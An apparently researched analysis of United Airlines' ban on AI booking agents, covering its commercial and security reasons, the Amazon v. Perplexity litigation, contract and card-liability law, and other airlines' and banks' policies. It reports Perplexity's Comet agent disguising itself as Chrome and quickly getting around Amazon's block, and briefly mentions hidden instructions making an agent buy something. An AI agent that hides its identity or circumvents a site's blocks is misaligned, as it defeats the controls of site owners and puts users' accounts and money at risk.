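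Hollister also complained that chatbots confuse customers by drawing on Reddit and Wikipedia, and said that AI systems should treat the airline as the "source of truth". But United's new website terms forbid anyone to ground AI answers in its data without permission, so a chatbot that complies has to rely more on the sources he distrusts. The two positions are consistent if United means to supply the data later to companies that accept its conditions.

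St. George fears future charges because of the money going into AI. He expects the industry to attract "a trillion dollars of capital" and said "someone's going to have to pay for that". Airlines don't pay such charges today. JetBlue has about $8.4 billion in debt and finance leases and hasn't made an annual profit since 2019.

AI companies might charge airlines for advertising instead of taking a commission. Expedia is already testing OpenAI's new advertising products, according to PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct*. If airlines had to advertise to get onto an agent's shortlist, the effect on their costs would be much the same as that of a commission.

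Even a small charge would noticeably reduce United's profit. United earned $1.3 billion before tax in the third quarter and carried 49.5 million customers, or about $26 per customer. If an AI company took 3% of a $300 ticket, it would get $9, about a third of United's average pre-tax profit per customer. If one customer in ten booked this way, United would pay about $45 million a quarter, between 3% and 4% of its pre-tax earnings. The 3% and the one in ten are assumptions, and the net cost would be lower if some of those customers would otherwise have used an online agency that also charges United.

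For now, agents compare well with other intermediaries. When Muse buys a ticket on united.com, United makes a direct sale and owes Meta nothing. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com and Priceline, thinks AI channels could reduce what it spends on finding customers, according to Boursorama's *Booking s'envole à Wall Street, l'IA séduit les analystes*. Booking is an intermediary that pays other intermediaries for customers. Only around 65% of its consumer business comes to it directly, and its marketing costs rose 11% in the second quarter, faster than its bookings, PhocusWire (2026) reported. United's commercial objection is to what agents might charge once customers depend on them.

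### Losing customers to other airlines

An agent could steer travellers away from United because a rival pays more, or because its model is biased against United. Those travellers might never learn that United had a suitable flight. Some online agencies and comparison sites could do this too, but they usually show a page of alternatives, whereas an agent may present three flights or buy one.

The ban creates a similar risk more directly. An agent designed to complete tasks has a reason to prefer an airline where it can finish the purchase over United, where it has to hand the traveller back to a form. That alternative exists, because Delta and American have both left some room for agents.

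Henry Harteveldt, an analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, told CBS News that the ban won't make United's good fares easier to find, though he doesn't expect them to become harder to find either, since comparison sites still list them. He reads the ban as a refusal to add another intermediary, one that could be more powerful than the search engines, comparison sites and online agencies United already faces.

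United probably risks little on routes where it has the only nonstop flight. Kirby told Stratechery that even people who don't care which airline they fly will pay more for a nonstop, and an agent that knows its user's preferences should do the same. The risk is greater where several airlines fly at similar times and prices.

The ban could also annoy some of United's best customers. A consultant who flies every week and always chooses United might well tell an agent to book only United flights. That agent would save the consultant time without weakening their loyalty, but the ban applies to it too.

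### Searches that end in no booking

Harteveldt's second commercial reason is that flight searches cost airlines money. For each search, a computer has to find combinations of flights with free seats and price each combination. The airline pays for that work whether or not anyone buys, and Harteveldt thinks United wants to avoid the expense of a "surge of AI bot flight searches".

He didn't say how much a search costs, and United hasn't either. The table below assumes that each search costs a tenth of a cent and that one in ten of the trips people look up ends in a United booking. The numbers of searches are also assumptions.

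| Who is searching | Searches per trip | Searches per United booking | Cost per United booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person comparing a few dates | 20 | 200 | $0.20 |
| An agent that compares more dates and airports, once | 60 | 600 | $0.60 |
| An agent that checks five pairs of dates every hour for 30 days | 3,600 | 36,000 | $36 |

An agent that searches once costs United 40 cents more than a person does, which is trivial compared with a $300 fare. An agent that keeps checking the price costs more than the $26 the airline earned on its average customer, though one booking can cover several passengers and flights. If a search costs only a hundredth of a cent, the cost of the repeated checks falls to $3.60, which United could absorb more easily.

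A ratio of 36,000 searches per booking is within the range that the bot-detection company Kasada says airlines can now see. People rarely check a fare every hour for a month because it's tedious, but software can do it for millions of users at once. The cost of these searches could therefore grow quickly even if each user wanted only one ticket.

The cost of agents' searches is a reason to limit searches, but it doesn't justify a ban on buying. United could allow each agent a certain number of searches a day, or charge for any beyond that. Only a purchase makes the searches worth paying for, so an agent that may search but not buy would leave United with the cost and possibly no sale. United's website terms avoid this by banning agents' searches as well, but an agent can still go to a comparison site, and United may still have to supply the fares shown there.

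Nobody has published how many searches agents make on united.com, so the size of the surge is unknown. It could be large even if agents book few tickets, because an agent watching fares can search thousands of times without buying anything.

### The autumn 2026 figures

The best-known figures on bookings by AI agents come from Uber, where agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides in the week of Halloween, or roughly 1.6 in every million trips and deliveries. The company's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, gave these figures on the third-quarter earnings call, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026). The week's total of about 320 million is plausible, since Uber (2026) reported 4.06 billion trips for the third quarter, or about 310 million a week.

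Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, explained that an agent can save little time, because booking a ride in the app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite meal takes 90, etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026) reports. The delivery company DoorDash has also had only a few hundred orders from agents.

Agents suit flights better than taxis, because comparing and booking flights takes much longer than ordering a ride. The travel industry's figures are less precise but seem higher. Booking Holdings said in the summer that visitors sent by AI models accounted for less than 1% of its room nights, and that this share had barely changed. By its third-quarter call, the share at Booking.com was still well below 1%, but traffic had been growing faster in the previous few weeks. The company credited new versions of ChatGPT and a wider partnership with OpenAI.

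Booking's and Uber's figures measure different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a hotel, follows a link and books it by hand counts towards Booking's share. United still allows people to buy flights this way. The share of rooms that an agent booked from start to finish must be smaller, and Booking hasn't given that figure.

If United's customers used AI agents at Uber's rate, about 78 of the 49.5 million people it carried in the third quarter would have been booked through one. At a rate of 1%, the number would have been 495,000. United says only that agents have brought it few bookings, so the true number could be almost anywhere in the lower part of that range.

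Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said people who arrive from AI agents are keen to buy, but there aren't many of them. "We haven't seen it change the way they're actually doing booking," she told CNBC, as quoted in The City Weekly's *Expedia CEO says AI agents aren't changing booking habits — yet*. Gorin expects travellers to keep coming to Expedia because they want someone to answer the phone when a trip goes wrong. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and Expedia's shares had just fallen about 12% after a weak forecast, but her account fits the numbers from Booking.

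Surveys point to much more interest than this, though more in planning trips with AI than in letting it make the decisions. According to PYMNTS, a payments-news company with its own research arm, 70% of consumers are interested in using agents to plan travel. The airline association IATA found that 49% of more than 10,000 travellers had already planned a trip with AI. But in a Booking.com survey of about 37,000 people, reported in Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg*, only 12% were comfortable with AI making decisions on its own.

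That could change quickly. In Marketplace's *What role will AI play in travel and hospitality?* (2026), Bank of America analyst Shaun Kelley compares the reluctance to use agents to the early reluctance to type a credit card number into a website. He expects agents to catch on "dramatically faster" than the internet did, but gave no date or number. The recent acceleration at Booking supports his view somewhat, though a few weeks of growth from a tiny base is weak evidence.

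United's timing makes commercial sense if Kelley is right. A ban costs United almost nothing while agents bring in only a handful of bookings. If United waited until they brought in one in ten, a ban would put those sales at risk, and an AI company would be in a strong position to ask for a commission. Hollister thinks hotels made roughly this mistake. But the timing also fits the security argument, because it is easier to keep customers from sharing passwords with agents before millions have done so.

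### Whether security is a pretext

United's press release gave security and federal rules as the reasons for the ban and left out Kirby's commercial reason. Kirby stated that reason publicly, with press in the audience, so United was hardly using the other reasons as a cover for it. According to O'Connell, he said at the time that agents had great potential but needed policing for both commercial and privacy reasons.

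Boris Kreiman, whose company builds agent technology, gave O'Connell the most sensible answer. He considers the security concerns legitimate and says the ban also "conveniently protects United's direct-booking economics". Kreiman would benefit if airlines opened up to agents, so his concession on security is more persuasive than his suspicion about United's financial motive.

The reported mistakes and leaks involving Muse would worry a cautious airline, whatever it stood to gain from a ban, but they don't explain why United's ban is so broad. United also bars agents that only compare fares on united.com, which requires no password, and agents that buy through an online agency, which could buy the wrong ticket but don't need access to a MileagePlus account. If United were worried only about its customers' accounts, it would probably have written a narrower rule. A ban this broad is more consistent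 with also wanting to keep out a new middleman.

The exceptions also fit the commercial explanation. Google Flights and Kayak may keep using AI to help people find fares, and travel agencies may use their own AI tools if United agrees. United already knows these middlemen and has some say over how they sell its tickets. They are also easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong, so a security officer might have made the same exceptions.

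United's next decisions should be more informative. Colhoun notes that United can still authorise outside agents. An AI company's agent that never held the customer's password, couldn't spend miles and needed the customer's approval for every purchase would address most of United's stated concerns about accounts. If United still refused such an agent, or admitted only companies that promised never to charge the airline, the security explanation would look weak. Kreiman also warns that a ban may make customers less safe by pushing them to give their logins to less reputable services.

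Islands reported that critics also see a double standard in United's use of AI for its own customer care. Kirby's Stratechery interviewer noted approvingly that the airline also uses language models to write its explanations of delays.

This criticism isn't very strong as an argument about security, because United can test its own system, limit what it may do and correct its mistakes, but can't do any of this with Muse. A shop that uses self-checkout machines doesn't have to let customers bring their own. The criticism is stronger against any suggestion that United is defending human contact. A customer who dislikes United's automated service might reasonably want an AI agent to deal with it for them, and the ban removes that option while the automated service stays.

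## What the law lets United enforce

United can turn an agent away from its website or cancel a ticket without asking a court. It would have to go to court to make Meta keep Muse off united.com or to collect damages. The closest precedent is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Amazon won an early order against the Comet browser in March 2026 but lost it on appeal in August. The appeals court found that Comet's users, rather than Perplexity, were entering Amazon's computers. That makes the main US anti-hacking law hard to use against agents that run on a traveller's own computer. But the ruling may not protect Muse, and it hardly affects claims based on contracts.

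### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The dispute began in November 2024, before Comet existed. Amazon discovered that Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature was placing orders through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies reached a deal. Amazon says Perplexity broke that promise in August 2025, when Comet began shopping in customers' accounts.

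In a letter of 31 October demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) said that Comet had then presented itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity had refused to make it identify itself as an agent. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

Amazon sued in San Francisco four days after the letter, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. Amazon likened Perplexity to "any other intruder" in its complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025). Perplexity answered that Amazon was really protecting its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

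On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. She barred Comet from password-protected parts of Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*.

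Chesney was extending a principle from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that logged into Facebook with its users' passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the principle as allowing a website to revoke an outside company's access even if the users consent. The *Power Ventures* court imagined a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box. If the friend arrives with a shotgun, the bank can ban the friend even if the customer objects.

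The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, paused it in mid-March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August.

### Why the court said the user was entering Amazon

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, to win under this part of the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what Amazon had authorised. It also had to prove that Perplexity obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as "protected".

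Chesney had concentrated on authorisation. The appeals court asked first whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. It took its definition from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, in which access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The judges then looked at what happens when a Comet user asks the browser's agent, the Assistant, to find something on Amazon:

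1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction about what to do on the page.
4. The Assistant carries it out in the user's browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers".

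Amazon argued that choosing the steps was enough. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a saved address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, as quoted by Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

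The court sided with Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the judges wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and that Perplexity didn't also access it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

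The "tool" point matters less than it seems to. A drone is a tool too, but its pilot is responsible for where it flies, and both the customer and Perplexity were steering Comet. The deciding factor was whose computer sent the requests. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion both legally and technically. The publishers' group News/Media Alliance had argued the opposite, that customers cannot give another company their right to enter a password-protected area once the website has told that company to stay out.

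The court also explained why *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the company in that case had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the judges had assumed there was access and mostly discussed whether it was authorised.

Because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits, the judges resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. They worried that Amazon's reading would make criminals of ordinary customers, since a shopper who asked Comet to buy toothpaste might be helping Perplexity commit a crime. National Law Review identifies conspiracy and aiding and abetting as the charges the court had in mind.

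Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges thought shoppers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use, if it gave them a worse experience. They found Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice. This part of the ruling should worry United more than Amazon, because security is United's main public reason for the ban and the airline has cited no incident on its own systems.

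### What the ruling left open

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to the evidence about Comet. ZwillGen notes that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Because it was considering a preliminary injunction, the court was only predicting who would win. A footnote adds that the outcome doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

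On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon changed its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by 1 December a federal judge had narrowed the new complaint but let Amazon go ahead with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads. If those versions do some of their browsing from Perplexity's servers, the case could soon produce a ruling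 on a design much closer to Muse's.

### Whether the reasoning covers Muse

Muse's browser runs in Meta's data centres, so Meta's computers contact United's. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. According to National Law Review, other facts could also change the result, including whether a company controls the login and whether an agent acts without a specific instruction from its user.

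Muse has some of these features. Meta's system holds the customer's login, and its Sentinel check must approve what Muse sends to the internet. Meta built these safeguards to protect its users, but United could use them as evidence that Meta controls the visit.

Meta's best answer is that each customer has a separate virtual machine, much like a rented computer. Someone who connects to their office computer from home and buys a plane ticket is still the buyer, even though the request comes from their employer's building. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, cites a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that kept its customers' video recorders on its own premises. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button.

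Meta therefore has a respectable defence, but United would start from a much better position than Amazon had against Comet. Meta has promised a version of Muse in which only the user holds the key to the machine, which would presumably help Meta here too.

Even if United proved access, it would also have to show that the access was unauthorised. The Ninth Circuit decided in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting publicly available data isn't access without authorisation, so the CFAA probably doesn't apply if Muse looks up fares on united.com without logging in. It could apply if Muse logs in to a password-protected MileagePlus account, but under *Power Ventures*, breaching the website's terms isn't enough on its own. In that case, Facebook had also sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop and had tried to block it, so United would be wise to write to Meta directly.

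United would also have to prove the $5,000 in losses. Mostly technical losses count, such as the cost of investigating a break-in or restoring data. Commissions that United might have to pay in the future wouldn't count, nor would lost sales of checked bags.

Because the court said the traveller is the one entering, United might try to use the CFAA against the traveller instead. Goldman raises this possibility about Amazon's customers. It seems remote, because the traveller is using their own account, breaking the terms isn't in itself hacking, and the judges were plainly trying to keep ordinary users out of criminal trouble.

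### Chicago or California

The August ruling binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. United is based in Chicago, which is in the Seventh Circuit. A judge there would study the ruling, since it was the first on the question by a federal appeals court, but could read the CFAA differently.

United may not be able to sue in Chicago, though, because Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity are all based in California. In 2014 United filed a case in a Chicago federal court against the founder of Skiplagged, a website that helps travellers find hidden-city tickets. The judge dismissed the case the next year because the founder neither lived nor did business there. United would have a better chance of keeping a case against Meta in Chicago, because Meta has many customers in Illinois.

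Airlines for America, a trade group that includes United, filed its own brief in Amazon's case before United announced its ban, according to SCC Online's list of lawyers.

### Blocking without a lawsuit

Amazon lost its injunction, but the ruling did not require it to let Comet in. United may likewise refuse an agent's requests, ask for another proof of identity or suspend an account that breaks its rules. A company can generally choose how it sells, although airlines also have to make their websites accessible to people with disabilities. Each airline can decide for itself whether to shut agents out, but airlines that agreed to do so together would risk an antitrust case.

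A block is also useful as evidence, because an AI company that works around one can hardly claim it thought it had permission. National Law Review lists circumvention among the facts that might have changed the outcome for Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini mentions a possible claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. That law fits United's situation poorly, because fares are facts and copyright doesn't protect facts.

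### Who has agreed to United's terms

A website's terms become a contract only if the user had fair notice of them and did something that shows agreement. A site normally meets both requirements by having users click a box beside the words "I agree", but it often meets neither if it only links to the terms at the bottom of the page. In the 2014 case *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms behind such a link because he had never read them and nothing had prompted him to.

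A visitor who knows a website's terms has a weaker argument that they aren't binding. In *Register.com v. Verio*, a 2004 case in New York, Verio used software to query a database of website owners every day. The terms appeared only after each answer, but the appeals court enforced them because Verio knew the terms and kept submitting queries.

United's claim that an agent's visit binds everyone involved is strongest against the traveller who uses the agent. A traveller who has software tick the box still accepts the contract of carriage. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person being bound. A traveller who told Muse to buy the ticket can hardly deny that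 the purchase is attributable to them.

Under federal rules, passengers aren't bound by terms that restrict refunds or impose monetary penalties unless they get conspicuous written notice of the main points with the ticket. So if United wanted to keep the fare after cancelling a booking made by an AI agent, a sentence in its contract of carriage might not be enough.

Miles have less legal protection. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), a frequent flyer argued that Northwest had thrown him out of its loyalty programme in bad faith because he complained too often. The Supreme Court held that federal airline law blocked that claim. A MileagePlus member who loses miles for using an agent would have to show that United broke the programme's written rules, which United drafted.

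Binding Meta is much harder. In a court brief described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity said Amazon had acknowledged that Perplexity wasn't a party to Amazon's Conditions of Use. United drafted its terms to avoid that weakness, but it can't bind a company just by stating in a contract that the company is bound. United would have to show that Meta knew the terms and then itself used the site.

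United can easily show that Meta knows its terms by sending Meta a copy. Showing that Meta uses the site is harder. Meta would quote the Ninth Circuit and argue that the visitors to united.com are Meta's customers, not Meta. United could reply that the court was interpreting one word in a hacking law, and that Muse's visits come from Meta's own machines, much as the queries in *Register.com* came from Verio's.

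United could also pursue Meta over its employees' use of united.com. An engineer who tests Muse on the site as part of the job is using it for Meta. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in the Perplexity case indicated that a claim about that company's employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). United could look for similar evidence against Meta.

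A passenger may also not know that someone else's AI agent is booking the ticket. When a daughter's AI agent buys her father's ticket, ordinary agency law binds him if he asked her to arrange the trip or if he later accepts the ticket, which he does at the latest when he flies. Before that, he could reasonably say that he never agreed to a ban on software he didn't know she was using.

A company that can show a contract can obtain a substantial remedy. LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument on appeal in the *hiQ* case, but according to Ropes & Gray, the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with hiQ consenting to $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

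### Claims that don't need Meta's agreement

United could also sue Meta for interfering with its contracts with customers, whether or not Meta had agreed to United's terms. United would have to prove that Meta knew of those contracts, intentionally caused customers to break them, and harmed United by doing so.

The first part is simple, because everyone knows airline passengers have contracts. The second is arguable. Meta advertises that Muse can book trips, but the customer chooses United, and Meta could say it supplies a general-purpose tool. That defence would weaken if United asked Meta to remove united.com from Muse and Meta refused, as it did when Amazon made the same request.

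Proving harm may be United's biggest obstacle. A customer who uses Muse pays the full fare, so United has made a sale it might otherwise have lost. United could argue that the extra searches cost it money or that it sells less extra legroom and baggage, but it would need figures to support this. It seems more likely to win an injunction than large damages.

A trespass claim has a similar weakness. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages aren't trespass unless they damage a computer system or impair how it works. One agent buying one ticket wouldn't do either, though millions of agents checking fares every hour might.

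Goldman suggests a more encouraging precedent for United. In 2007, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up concert tickets. The facts are unclear, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers operated the software, and RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Muse's users aren't hoarding scarce tickets, but the case shows that a software company can't always escape liability because its customers operate the software.

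### How airlines have fared before

Airlines have been suing companies that automate or resell their bookings for two decades, with mixed results:

| Case | What the airline objected to | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Southwest v. BoardFirst, Texas, 2007 | A service that checked passengers in for a fee | Southwest won on breach of contract and got an injunction |
| Southwest v. Kiwi, Texas, 2021 | An online agency that copied fares and resold tickets without permission | Southwest got a preliminary injunction for breach of contract |
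| American v. Skiplagged, Texas, 2024 | A site that sold or promoted hidden-city tickets | A jury awarded American about $9.4 million for copyright infringement |
| Ryanair v. Booking, Delaware, 2024–25 | Ticket sales that used a password-protected part of Ryanair's site | Ryanair won a CFAA verdict, and the judge then threw it out |

The oldest of these cases, Southwest's against BoardFirst, is the most like United's. Southwest didn't assign seats, so the first passengers to check in got the best choice. BoardFirst's customers gave it their names and confirmation numbers, and its staff checked them in as soon as Southwest allowed. The customers had consented, as Muse's users do. But Southwest's terms prohibited commercial use of its site, and BoardFirst kept using the site after Southwest wrote to complain. The judge found that BoardFirst had accepted the terms by using the site while knowing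 about them.

Kiwi lost for much the same reason. Southwest didn't want online agencies to sell its tickets, and Kiwi kept selling them after receiving letters about the terms. In both cases the defendant's own staff or systems used the website, which is easier to show for Muse than for Comet.

American won a jury award against Skiplagged because Skiplagged had used American's logo. An AI company could avoid that liability by leaving United's logo out of its app, so the case helps United very little.

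Ryanair's case against Booking comes closest to a successful use of the CFAA. The jury found that Booking had induced another company to enter the protected part of Ryanair's site, which suggests that a company may be liable even if it gets someone else to do the accessing. However, the jury put Ryanair's loss at $5,000, the legal minimum, and in January 2025 the judge decided that Ryanair hadn't proved even that much. Even a large company can fail to meet this requirement, so United should start tracking its technical costs before it sues.

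### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Suppose Muse buys a nonrefundable $300 ticket to Lansing for someone who wanted Los Angeles, and the traveller notices too late to cancel for free. Between the traveller and United, the traveller most likely pays. The drafters' commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats a program as a tool and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

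The Act does let people cancel some mistaken purchases. For example, someone who types 11 passengers instead of 1 can cancel if the seller's website gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they act promptly and haven't benefited from the purchase. This is unlikely to help Muse's user, because airline websites show the details before payment and the exception covers errors made by the individual, whereas here the user's software made the error.

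Under ordinary contract law, a buyer can also cancel a mistaken purchase if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. United has no reason to suspect that a passenger who books a flight to Lansing meant to go elsewhere. But if an agent retries after an error message and buys two seats on the same flight for the same person, United's system can detect that something is wrong, and the traveller has a decent argument for returning one.

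The bank may not help either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. It defines an unauthorised charge as one made by another person who had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder got no benefit. A traveller who stored a card with Muse and asked it to book a trip has given it some authority. If courts also treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the CFAA, the charge may not count as one made by another person.

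Debit cards are riskier. If a customer gives someone a card or code, the law generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise, even if the transfers exceed what the customer wanted. The customer's liability for unauthorised transfers is limited to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days, and can rise to $500 or more after that.

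The traveller has a stronger case if an attacker used hidden instructions to make the agent buy something. The attacker is a person who had no authority to use the card and presumably made the purchase for their own benefit. A bank might still object that the traveller gave the agent the card voluntarily. These rules were written for stolen cards and tricked customers, and they don't clearly resolve that objection.

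If United cancels the ticket and keeps the money, a credit card holder can dispute the charge on the ground that United never delivered the flight. Federal law gives the customer 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge, and that period may end before United cancels a trip booked months ahead. These card protections don't cover miles, because miles are neither credit nor money in a bank account.

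That leaves the AI company, whose terms of service usually limit what it owes. But Meta says publicly that Muse asks for approval before a purchase, so if Muse bought the Lansing ticket without asking, the traveller could argue that Meta misled them about the product. Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

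If Muse did ask for approval, the traveller's case depends on the wording of the request. A traveller who tapped "approve" under a clear description of a flight to Lansing will struggle to recover the $300 from anyone. If the request said "Los Angeles", Meta looks responsible, and a screenshot of the request would be worth keeping.

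## How other companies restrict agents or let them in

Delta, American and Southwest, United's three largest US rivals, restrict agents less than United does. It's hard to tell how much less, because Delta and American have given only short statements to the press, and none of the three has named an outside agent that may buy a ticket. Outside aviation, JPMorgan Chase bars agents from operating customers' accounts, while Shopify enrols its shops in AI shopping channels by default.

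### Delta, American and Southwest

Delta lets properly authenticated AI tools complete certain bookings, according to Travel Noire's summary of the airline's November statement. It isn't clear which bookings qualify. It also isn't clear whether "authenticated" means that Delta has verified which company runs the tool or that the customer has logged in.

A month earlier, in October, UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which retells a report in The Verge, said that Delta didn't let agents book tickets. Delta may have changed its policy since, or it may have been blocking ordinary browser agents while allowing approved ones. Until Delta names the agents it accepts, a traveller shouldn't assume that Muse can book a Delta flight.

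Accounts also differ on who is responsible for an agent's mistake. Travel Noire writes that Delta's customers are responsible for authorising transactions, while news.at writes that they are responsible for whatever the assistant books. Only the first version gives the customer grounds to complain if an agent buys a ticket that nobody approved.

American's statement is looser. The airline allows some AI tools but reserves the right to block automated traffic, so a developer can't tell whether a particular purchase will go through.

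Southwest has published the most. Southwest Airlines (2026) described its ChatGPT plug-in as a way to "discover and shop for" flights and as the first step in a phased approach to booking with OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. Travellers still pay on Southwest's website, although Engadget wrote that the plug-in lets people book flights with ChatGPT. Booking inside ChatGPT may come later.

Agents can also buy Southwest tickets without the plug-in. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter who was already logged into Southwest's site told Perplexity's Comet browser to book a flight. Comet chose the fare, filled in the reporter's details, paused for confirmation as instructed, and then paid with the card stored in the reporter's loyalty account. One purchase doesn't show that Southwest approves of this, and the airline has sued companies that automated or resold its bookings.

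| Airline | Search | Purchase | Login | Responsibility for errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United | Needs written permission on its site and app | Banned, including through travel agencies | Agents may not use a customer's account | The customer risks losing the ticket |
| Delta | No public detail | Certain bookings | The tool must authenticate itself properly | The customer |
| American | No public detail | Some tools can help | No public detail | No public detail |
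| Southwest | Yes, in ChatGPT | The traveller pays on Southwest's site | On Southwest's site | No special rule announced |

Delta is also expanding Concierge, the assistant in its app. Delta says Concierge can now cancel an eligible flight during a conversation and then request a refund or issue a credit. United doesn't want outside agents to make this kind of account change, but a customer who uses Concierge doesn't have to give another company a password.

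### JPMorgan Chase and other banks

JPMorgan announced on 13 October 2026 that it was barring outside AI agents from customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he said, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. A spokeswoman said the bank doesn't let third parties log in with customers' credentials, because doing so isn't safe.

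An agent can still read some information in a JPMorgan Chase account, such as the balance, if the customer connects the account through Plaid or a similar service. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that an agent can't send money or pay bills, and that the bank has set no date for allowing this. JPMorgan is more permissive in this respect than United, which doesn't let an agent look up a fare on its website without permission.

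JPMorgan is also changing its terms so that, from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The bank therefore forbids agents and makes customers bear the risk if they use one anyway. The clause may be weaker than it looks, because a contract can't remove federal protection against unauthorised transfers. But customers who willingly gave an agent their login would struggle to show that a transfer was unauthorised.

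Other banks drew the line in slightly different places:

- Citigroup bars agents from logging in or making transactions, but allows limited read-only access through approved services.
- Wells Fargo doesn't block agents outright. Under terms effective from 24 November, customers use them at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised.
- Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents and is building a connection that would let approved ones check balances and do research without moving money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.
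- Bank of America wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account, and is still working out who would be liable for payments by agents, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports.

The banks' security argument resembles United's, and both cases lack reports of damage. IBTimes UK notes that October's reports about agents acting on their own didn't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

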